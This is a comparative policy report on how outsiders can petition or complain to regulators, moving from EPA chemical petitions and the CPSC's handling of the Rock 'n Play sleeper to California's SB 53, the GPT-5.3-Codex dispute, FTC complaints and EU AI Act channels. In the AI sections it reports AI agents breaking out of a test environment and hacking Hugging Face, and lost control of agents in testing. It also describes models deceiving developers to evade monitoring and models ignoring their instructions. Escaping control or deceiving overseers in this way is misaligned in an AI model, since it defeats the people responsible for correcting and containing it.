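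Bergeson and colleagues, whose law firm represents chemical companies, object on more practical grounds. The EPA normally spends 9 to 12 months deciding whether to give a chemical priority, and another 3 to 3.5 years evaluating its risks, before it writes a rule. A successful petition skips both stages, so the agency must write a rule about a risk it has not defined, with staff it needs for other chemicals. Bergeson and colleagues propose that a successful petition send the chemical to the start of the process.

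This is the strongest objection, because a rule without a risk evaluation could easily fail in court. But under their proposal, a petitioner who had proved an unreasonable risk at trial could wait more than four years before the EPA began to write a rule. A shorter evaluation that used the trial evidence would address much of their concern. Court orders on petitions have so far displaced little of the EPA's work, since the only order to begin a rule restricting a chemical was the one the Ninth Circuit set aside.

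### Hazards that companies have not disclosed

The two sides in the fluoride dispute disagreed about what published studies meant for children who drink water containing 0.7 mg/L of fluoride. The case shows what court review can add to a petition, but not how anyone could find a hidden defect.

Other parts of section 21 come closer to addressing that problem. A petitioner who asks for testing can win by proving that the EPA has too little information about a chemical and that people are substantially exposed to it, without proving that the chemical is dangerous. The act refers to information "available to the Administrator", so studies that a company has kept to itself should not count against the petitioner. The standard is still demanding. In 2017 the EPA denied two petitions for tests on flame retardants because the petitioners had not shown that existing data were insufficient.

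She could instead ask for a rule that makes companies hand over studies they have already done. But if the EPA refuses, she must prove in court that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and the studies she wants may be the only proof.

The EPA can grant such a request without a lawsuit. In August 2010 it agreed to demand unpublished health and safety studies on cadmium, a toxic metal, after four groups petitioned about cadmium in toy jewellery and other products. It issued the rule on 3 December 2012. Eleven days later it announced it was withdrawing the rule, citing confusion among companies about what it covered.

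## Consumer products: defects the regulator knows about but may not publish

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees products such as lawn mowers and baby strollers, routinely receives reports of defects that the public has not heard about. A company must report to the CPSC if it has information that reasonably suggests a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of injury or death. But section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits what the CPSC may tell the public about a named company.

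### Notice, accuracy and the exceptions

Section 6(b) applies when the public could readily tell from the information who made the product. *Public disclosure of information* (15 U.S.C. 2055) requires the CPSC to send the company a summary at least 15 days before publication and let it comment. Congress cut this period from 30 days to 15 in 2008. The CPSC must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the act's purposes. If the company asks, the CPSC generally has to publish the company's comments too.

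If the company claims that a document is inaccurate and the CPSC still wants to publish it, the CPSC must give another five days' notice, during which the company can ask a federal court to block publication. The CPSC can request a fast ruling, which the court must then issue within 30 days. A contested disclosure can therefore take about seven weeks even with a fast ruling.

The law gives stricter protection to a company's own defect report. The CPSC cannot publish the report at all unless an exception applies.

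| Situation | Other information that identifies the company | The company's own defect report |
|---|---|---|
| No exception applies | 15 days' notice | No publication |
| The company agrees to publication, or the CPSC accepts a written settlement | 15 days' notice | Publication after notice |
| The CPSC publishes a finding that public health and safety require faster disclosure | Shorter notice | Publication after shorter notice |
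| The CPSC has formally proposed a rule | No notice | No publication |
| The CPSC has issued a complaint alleging a substantial product hazard | No notice | Publication |
| The CPSC has sued over an imminent hazard, or has reasonable cause to believe the product breaks a safety rule | No notice | Publication |

The exception for products that break a safety rule does not apply when the CPSC has never written a relevant rule, so defects in new kinds of product are easier to keep from the public. The section also treats companies and consumers differently, because it requires the CPSC to inform manufacturers, where practicable, of any significant risk of injury from their products.

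### What an outsider can file

Under 16 CFR Part 1051, *Procedure for Petitioning for Rulemaking*, anyone can petition the CPSC for a rule. Petitioners must give their name and address, identify the product, set out facts showing that a rule is necessary, and briefly describe the rule they want. The facts can come from personal experience, injury data or research.

Part 1051 does not cover enforcement petitions. If someone asks only for a recall, the CPSC's lawyers will not treat the letter as a petition. They must tell the sender how staff are handling it, but staff do not have to give the sender a decision on the recall.

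The commissioners must grant or deny a rulemaking petition "within a reasonable time", with no fixed deadline. They consider whether the product poses an unreasonable risk and whether a rule is reasonably necessary to reduce it, and weigh both against the CPSC's other priorities and its resources. The petitioner receives the staff's briefing package when the commissioners do, so she can read the staff's analysis before the decision. If the commissioners deny the petition, they must promptly give her written reasons, and she can file again if she has new information.

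The CPSC's guide, *Consumers Making a Petition for Rulemaking*, says staff generally take at least six months to make a recommendation, and a new regulation usually takes more than a year. It also says the commissioners may "defer" a petition, an option that Part 1051 does not mention.

The CPSC can have up to five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. In May 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats. According to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*, a federal court reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in July. One of the two remaining commissioners announced his resignation in August, leaving Peter Feldman as the only member, the law blog Retail Consumer Products Law reported. Trump nominated a second commissioner in October. The departures left fewer commissioners to decide petitions under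 Part 1051, whose text did not change.

A person who wants to warn others about one product can instead send a report to SaferProducts.gov, the CPSC's public database. The statute behind it, the U.S. Code's *Publicly available consumer product safety information database*, requires her to describe the harm, give her contact details, state that the report is accurate as far as she knows, and agree to its publication. Harm includes a risk of injury, so she does not have to wait for an accident. The CPSC publishes the report after the manufacturer has had a chance to comment, and section 6(b) does not restrict reports properly submitted this way. But the CPSC does not have to give the sender a reasoned answer, and section 6 still applies to any information of its own that it wants to add to the database. Readers may therefore see one parent's account of a near miss without learning that the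 CPSC has a dozen similar cases on file.

### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

In October 2009 Fisher-Price, owned by the toy company Mattel, began selling the Rock 'n Play, a bassinet that held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. Pediatricians had long advised parents to put babies to sleep on a firm, flat surface. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report based on thousands of company documents, found that Fisher-Price had no research showing that babies could safely sleep at an angle. The company's internal safety committee had called the product "unacceptable" without such research.

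In 2010 the CPSC proposed a rule that would have limited the angle of infant sleep products to five degrees. Fisher-Price objected, and the CPSC left inclined sleepers out of the rule. A private standards body later wrote a voluntary standard for them. A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee, which set the limit at 30 degrees, the angle of the Rock 'n Play.

Outsiders warned Fisher-Price early. In 2011 Canada stopped the company from marketing the product as a sleeper. In February 2013 Roy Benaroch, an American pediatrician, wrote to the company that parents were using it for routine sleep and that this was unsafe. Fisher-Price replied that the product met all applicable standards and that parents with concerns should ask their doctors. By then the company had received a report that a 15-week-old baby had died in the sleeper.

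The House report says that both Fisher-Price and the CPSC knew of deaths or injuries as early as 2012, but the CPSC did not raise the matter with the company until 6 February 2018, when it requested a full report. Ten days later, Fisher-Price acknowledged 14 deaths but denied that the product was defective or had caused any of them. CPSC staff had counted 17, and one official wrote to a colleague that the commissioners were "going to flip" when they saw the number.

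Fisher-Price then hired consultants, who calculated that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib or bassinet. CPSC staff rejected the comparison. They thought it made cribs look more dangerous than they were, because it relied on sales figures that greatly understated the number of cribs in use, since families hand cribs down or resell them. But staff did not think their own evidence was strong enough to establish a substantial hazard. The CPSC paid $248,000 for a study by Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher, and her colleagues.

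On 31 May 2018 the CPSC warned parents that babies had died in inclined sleepers and urged them to use the restraints. Because of section 6(b), the alert did not name the Rock 'n Play or Fisher-Price. Parents who owned a Rock 'n Play could not tell from the alert that their sleeper was the one that had alarmed the staff, and Fisher-Price kept selling it.

### How the death data got out

Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, asked the CPSC for injury data. CPSC staff sent it files without removing the names of manufacturers and products. Consumer Reports linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play and asked the CPSC for comment on 1 April 2019. The CPSC asked for the data back, but Consumer Reports refused to return it.

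The same day, the CPSC sent Fisher-Price a draft warning that named the product. It gave the company 24 hours to comment instead of 15 days, because babies might be in danger. On 4 April Fisher-Price proposed a recall in which it would stop sales but send existing owners only a new warning label. The CPSC wanted a refund option, and published its warning the next day. It announced the recall on 12 April, by which time Fisher-Price had sold 4.7 million sleepers. This was 11 days after the call from Consumer Reports and 430 days after the CPSC's own request for a full report.

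The CPSC's warning mentioned only ten deaths because it counted only those since 2015 in which a baby aged three months or older had rolled over. The recall notice gave a total of more than 30. Mannen's team completed its study that September and concluded that none of the inclined sleepers it had examined was safe for infant sleep.

The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding the 2019 Clearinghouse Data Breach* (2020) attributed the breach to "mismanagement and incompetence" and found no evidence that anyone had leaked the data deliberately or colluded with Consumer Reports. Staff had sent restricted business information or personal data to 556 recipients since 2010, but the agency had reported no more than 36. Consumer Reports destroyed the personal data but kept the information about companies.

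The House Committee on Oversight and Reform concluded that the product might still have been on sale in 2021 without this mistake. Robert Kaye, the CPSC's head of compliance, told the committee's staff that Mannen's preliminary findings and new reports of deaths had also prompted the warning. The CPSC might therefore have acted later in 2019 anyway. But it drafted the warning on the day Consumer Reports called, so the disclosure almost certainly determined the timing.

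The report is less convincing in its claim that the law prevented the CPSC from releasing any information about the deaths without lengthy proceedings. The CPSC could shorten the notice period by publishing a finding about public health and safety, and since 2008 such a finding has also allowed it to disclose a company's defect report. It used the shorter notice period in April 2019 without suing anyone. In 2018 it was much less sure of its evidence, and section 6(b) gave it a reason not to publish when it was uncertain.

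### The argument over confidentiality

Manufacturers' strongest argument for section 6(b) is that an official warning can ruin a sound product. The National Law Review points out that a company can do little after a wrongful disclosure except seek a retraction. The Rock 'n Play data and the complaints about sudden acceleration in Teslas both show why checking is useful. Fisher-Price said that one of the 15 deaths on the CPSC's original Rock 'n Play list involved a different product.

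The same article argues that confidentiality makes companies more candid, because they will share more information if they trust the CPSC to handle it carefully. This is plausible for early test results and internal doubts, but less so for information that companies must report by law anyway. Even in its confidential report, Fisher-Price denied that the product had caused any deaths.

Critics object mainly to the delay. Elliot Kaye, a former CPSC chairman, told Congress in 2019 that people die because of section 6(b). David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, said his agency could call for Takata airbags to be recalled because it was free to share what it knew. Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger, a consumer group, said the data the CPSC was trying to recover "would be public in any other agency", according to ISHN's *Safety agency probes data breach amid complaints about muzzling of hazard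 information*. Her claim is too broad, since the FDA also withholds some company information, but it is fair when the comparison is with NHTSA's complaint database.

A reasonable compromise would let the CPSC publish the number of reported deaths for a named product, along with the company's reply and a statement that the agency had not established the cause. That would have helped parents in 2018 without declaring the sleeper defective. The House committee's staff went further and recommended repealing section 6(b) and creating a public database of all known serious injuries and deaths. Congress last amended section 6 in 2008, and it was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026.

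### What a petitioner cannot cite

A parent petitioning for a rule on inclined sleepers in June 2018 could have cited pediatric guidelines, her own experience and any reports on SaferProducts.gov. Only Fisher-Price and the regulator knew that the company had acknowledged 14 deaths and that staff had counted 17, so she could not have cited those figures. Staff could have checked her petition against the confidential file, but if the commissioners had denied it, she would have struggled to find the new information she needed to file again.

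She could have asked for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal documents. Under the CPSC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), section 6(b) may delay the agency's answer beyond the usual time limits. The CPSC granted 55 such requests in full in fiscal year 2025, down from 136 the year before. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC FoIA Grants Plummet in FY2025 but Due to Filer Errors* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to requesters' errors, such as vague descriptions or contact details that did not work, so section 6(b) does not seem to explain it.

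A successful petition could have made some of the evidence public. Once the CPSC formally proposes a rule, it can release information about the rule's subject without first notifying the manufacturer, although the company's own defect report remains protected. But by the CPSC's own estimates, a petition filed in June 2018 would probably not have produced a final rule before the end of 2019, months after the recall. The CPSC issued a final rule banning inclined sleepers on 2 June 2021 (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2022).

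Congress can obtain information that a petitioner cannot, because section 6 does not let the CPSC withhold it from the responsible committees. In June 2021, the House committee published its staff report, which included Fisher-Price's 2018 account of the 14 deaths. The company had sent that account to the CPSC more than three years earlier.

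## Frontier AI in the United States: the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

Congress has not created a safety regulator for frontier AI models, so a person worried about one has no equivalent of the CPSC to petition. California comes closest to providing one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety promises and keep them, and it lets anyone report a serious incident to the state, though it doesn't entitle them to an answer.

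### What developers must publish

SB 53 covers general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must comply with that framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

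The framework must cover certain topics, such as testing thresholds, outside evaluators and the risks of models that the company uses only internally, but the developer largely decides what to promise on each. It can also revise the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it did under the framework, with the results. Outsiders can compare this summary with the framework to see whether the company appears to have kept its promises. The developer may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

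SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a banned statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on the violation's severity, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

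### Reports to the emergency office

SB 53 requires the California Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". A report must include the date, a brief description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. The list does not include the sender's name, which NHTSA and the NRC both require from petitioners.

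| Critical safety incident | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

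An outsider's discovery that a model will help design a weapon is therefore not a critical safety incident unless harm has followed. Only the last category, in which a model deceives its developer, covers a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The evidence for it would usually be in the developer's own logs, and someone using the released product is unlikely to see the deception.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state may therefore learn that an unreleased model is dangerous long before the public does.

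| Information | What the recipient must do | Can the public request it from the state? | Does the sender get a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's incident report | The emergency office must review it | No | Not required |
| An incident report from the public | The office may review it | No | Not required |
| A large developer's summary of internal-use risks | The office must restrict access to it | No | Not required |
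| A safety employee's report to the Attorney General | The law sets no duty to investigate | No | Not required |
| A safety employee's anonymous report inside a large developer | The company must generally share it with its directors and officers every quarter | The state may not have it | Monthly updates |

SB 53 therefore promises updates only to employees who use the company's internal channel, which is for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law also bans developers from retaliating against these staff for reporting certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

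The reports to the state are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so officials do not have to release them on request. The exemption is weaker than section 6(b), which bars the CPSC from publishing some company reports. The Attorney General and the emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

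From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summary is therefore unlikely to identify the models involved. If the office chooses not to review a report from the public, the incident need not appear in the summary.

California's general administrative law gives people the right to petition state agencies for a regulation, and within 30 days the agency must either deny the petition in writing or schedule a hearing. But people can petition only for general rules, and SB 53 gives the emergency office little power to make them.

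### The Midas Project's allegation

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework", according to Fortune (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, a model is High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

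OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, was more cautious than Altman. It said OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule this out, and was treating it as High as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests. In one test, which simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 80 percent of scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor.

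Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026) describes the group's argument in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber capability. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. The group said OpenAI had probably violated the law, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework.

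OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said it needed the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company had already made this point in a note in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions.

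The case depends mainly on whether the framework required more safeguards for this model than OpenAI had in place. The two sides disagreed less about which safeguards existed. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for about five months, but not in real time. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which the company shows that its protections are sufficient.

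### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists the risk of severe harm at each capability level in one column and the required safeguards in the next. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, which warns that a model that had long-range autonomy and could bypass OpenAI's technical controls might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

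OpenAI's reading has some merit. The framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and the only risk in this row that clearly involves a misaligned model is the one that mentions autonomy. If a model cannot act alone for long, the safeguard may have little to protect against.

Other parts of the framework favour the Midas Project. They list a model's lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make to show it is protected against a misaligned model. OpenAI compiles its safeguards and the evidence for them in a Safeguards Report, which its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses. Low autonomy therefore looks like something for OpenAI to demonstrate in the report rather than a reason to skip it. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any tracked category. If the cyber requirement applied only to models with long-range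 autonomy, it would largely repeat this entry.

Other readers also took the framework's requirement literally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analyst's post on the 2025 version, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after the release that he did not find the relevant documents ambiguous. On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though a judge could reasonably accept OpenAI's.

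Even under OpenAI's own reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for this, and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public test of how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Fortune that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

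The system card contains evidence for both sides. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions.

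OpenAI also used a different standard of proof for each capability. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. That is hard to defend when its tests for autonomy were weaker than its tests for cybersecurity.

The ambiguity might protect OpenAI if the Attorney General accused it of misdescribing its compliance, because SB 53 makes an exception for statements made in good faith. The law has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework, although a court could treat an honest misreading as less severe and set a lower penalty.

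OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by rewording the framework before the release, as the Midas Project said it should have. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing" given how low a floor SB 53 sets, since a developer may choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

The Midas Project based its complaint on two documents that OpenAI had published, so it needed no leak or experiment. It alleged that a precaution was missing, which anyone could check, and did not claim to have found a hidden defect in GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had described the safeguards in the system card but failed to apply them, this method would not have exposed the failure, since only staff or an investigator could have discovered it.

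### The response from the state

Nolan describes public allegations and mentions no filing, so it is unclear whether the Midas Project also sent a formal complaint to the Attorney General. A filing would have made little legal difference, because SB 53 has no procedure for complaints from outsiders, no deadline for answering them and no test for when the Attorney General should sue. In the terms used for the older regulators, the allegation counts as a complaint rather than a petition.

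The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI safety, but it would not confirm or deny any investigation. By mid-November 2026 it did not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have rejected the group's argument, may still be investigating, or may never have looked into the complaint. NHTSA, by contrast, gave the Tesla petitioners its reasons.

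In September the Midas Project made further allegations. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), an article in a Romanian business magazine, relays them from Fortune. OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it said it would assess every new model for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and give each category a risk level from one to three. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published no such levels for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

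OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explained how its practices met regulators' requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

This complaint is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because a reader can see whether the levels are in the published documents. If they are missing, OpenAI may have skipped the assessments, which could violate its own framework, or done them and kept the results internal. Keeping them internal may have broken SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it does under its framework. OpenAI's best answer is probably that the assessments under the Preparedness Framework satisfied both documents.

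California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53 or the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and there is no evidence that the Midas Project's allegations led to the suit.

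The older laws offer Bonta some remedies that SB 53 does not. The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, as well as penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

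Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. IBTimes UK reported that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. An outsider could not have found that number by comparing published documents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate

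The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers most companies, including AI companies. Under 16 CFR 2.2, any person or organisation may ask it to investigate a matter within its jurisdiction. The request should be a signed statement that describes the alleged violation, includes any available supporting information, and gives the accused company's name and address. There is no official form. The FTC generally keeps the sender's name confidential, so someone unwilling to be named in a public NRC petition could still write to the FTC.

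The regulation does not require the FTC to grant or deny a request, or to explain why it has not acted. The sender does not become a party to any case that follows, and FTC investigations are usually not public. A request is therefore, in effect, a complaint. The general right to petition for a rule also applies to the FTC, but such a petition would not get a particular model investigated.

A request to the FTC also has to describe a safety fault as an unfair or deceptive practice. Deception is easier to argue when a company has made specific promises, because the complainant can compare them with what the product does. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. That is hard to show for a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused.

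On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, filed a complaint with the FTC about OpenAI's GPT-4. The group called the model biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and asked the FTC to open an investigation and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4. Like the Midas Project three years later, the group drew on OpenAI's publications, including a system card that described many of the model's risks.

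On 13 July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records about the company's data security and about false statements its products had made about real people. The FTC has not said publicly that the complaint prompted this inquiry. Some of the demand overlapped with the complaint, and it became public three and a half months after the complaint was filed. But the FTC also had other reasons to investigate, since ChatGPT was receiving intense public attention and OpenAI had disclosed in March that a bug had exposed some users' data. The FTC does not appear to have announced a result.

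On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry has no known link to the 2023 complaint or to the Midas Project's allegations.

### Other state laws and the FRONTIER bill

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires incident reports within 72 hours and more detailed frameworks. SB 53 gives outsiders no right to petition, which suggests that the RAISE Act doesn't either.

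Illinois also has a law on frontier developers, SB 315. It is unclear whether that law offers outsiders anything more than California's does.

Members of both parties introduced the federal FRONTIER bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would let the public report incidents to a new office in the Department of Commerce. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would not have to act on a report from the public.

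## Frontier AI in the European Union: complaints and expert alerts

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a regulator with legal power over frontier AI models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces the rules on these models in the AI Act, passed in 2024. The Act's term for the most capable models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 55, their developers must test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But members of the public have no formal right to complain to the Office if they think a developer has broken Article 55.

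### Who can complain, and about what

Article 85 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national body that polices products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline and does not require a reasoned answer.

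The AI Office acts as the authority for some AI systems. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that these include systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which is true of ChatGPT. However, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the online form for such complaints, excludes alleged infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain developers' main duties for their models. A researcher who finds that ChatGPT will help design a weapon can therefore complain about the chatbot but not about the model's safety testing, and she may struggle to name a rule that the chatbot itself has broken.

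Article 89(2) covers Articles 53 to 55, but only "downstream providers" can use it, meaning companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) calls for evidence that they qualify, reasons for the complaint and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. They cannot file anonymously, and few will want to accuse a supplier they depend on. According to PPC Land, the Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the file, and the accused developer can read the file to defend itself.

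People "professionally connected" to a model's developer have a separate channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts anonymous reports and lets Commission staff and the whistleblower exchange messages through a secure inbox. It is the only one of these channels with a published timetable for telling an individual what the Office has done. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, published by eucrim, gives the timetable.

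| Channel | Who can use it | What the sender must provide | What the AI Office owes the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 complaint | Anyone, for systems the Office supervises | Name, contact details, country and a detailed description | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside its remit |
| Article 89(2) complaint | Downstream providers | Name, contact details, evidence of status, reasons and facts | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit |
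| Whistleblower report | People professionally connected to a developer | A report, with no name required | Confirmation within 7 working days, a reply on whether it is competent within 14, and feedback within three months, or exceptionally six |
| Article 90 qualified alert | The scientific panel | The developer's point of contact, the facts and the reasons | A decision within two weeks on whether to act |

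The Office treats complaints and whistleblower reports as confidential, and none of these procedures requires it to publish its answer. People who use either complaint procedure can count on little beyond an acknowledgement, as with California's channel for incident reports.

### How a qualified alert works

The scientific panel is a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets the panel send the Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a general-purpose model. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.

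The second ground concerns whether a model should be classified as having systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The Commission can also give this classification to a model trained with less computation, which makes its developer subject to Article 55. An alert about a defect in a leading model that already has this classification would normally rely on the first ground, because the second adds little.

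"Reason to suspect" is a modest standard of proof, and the panel does not have to show that anyone has been hurt. The risk must still be specific. A repeatable way to make a widely used model help with a biological weapon would probably be enough, but a general fear that models are becoming too capable probably would not.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but at least a simple majority of the whole panel must approve it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting against the alert. The panel's rules could reduce this effect, because the regulation requires the panel to include a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object normally count as agreeing.

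The Office must process an alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. It can first ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. The Office then decides whether to use its powers over the developer or close the alert.

Two weeks is much shorter than NHTSA's 120 days for a car petition or the EPA's 90 for a chemical one, but the regulation does not require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert. It does require reasons when the Office refuses other requests, such as the panel's request that the Commission demand documents from a developer. In the terms used for the older regulators, that request is closer to a petition than an alert is.

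Article 90 also provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so the Commission is about as free not to act as the FDA was in *Heckler v. Chaney*.

It is unclear whether the public would hear about an alert. The regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts. It makes exceptions where publication would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Members also sign a declaration of confidentiality, so they could not easily go to the press if the Office ignored them.

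### What the Commission can do next

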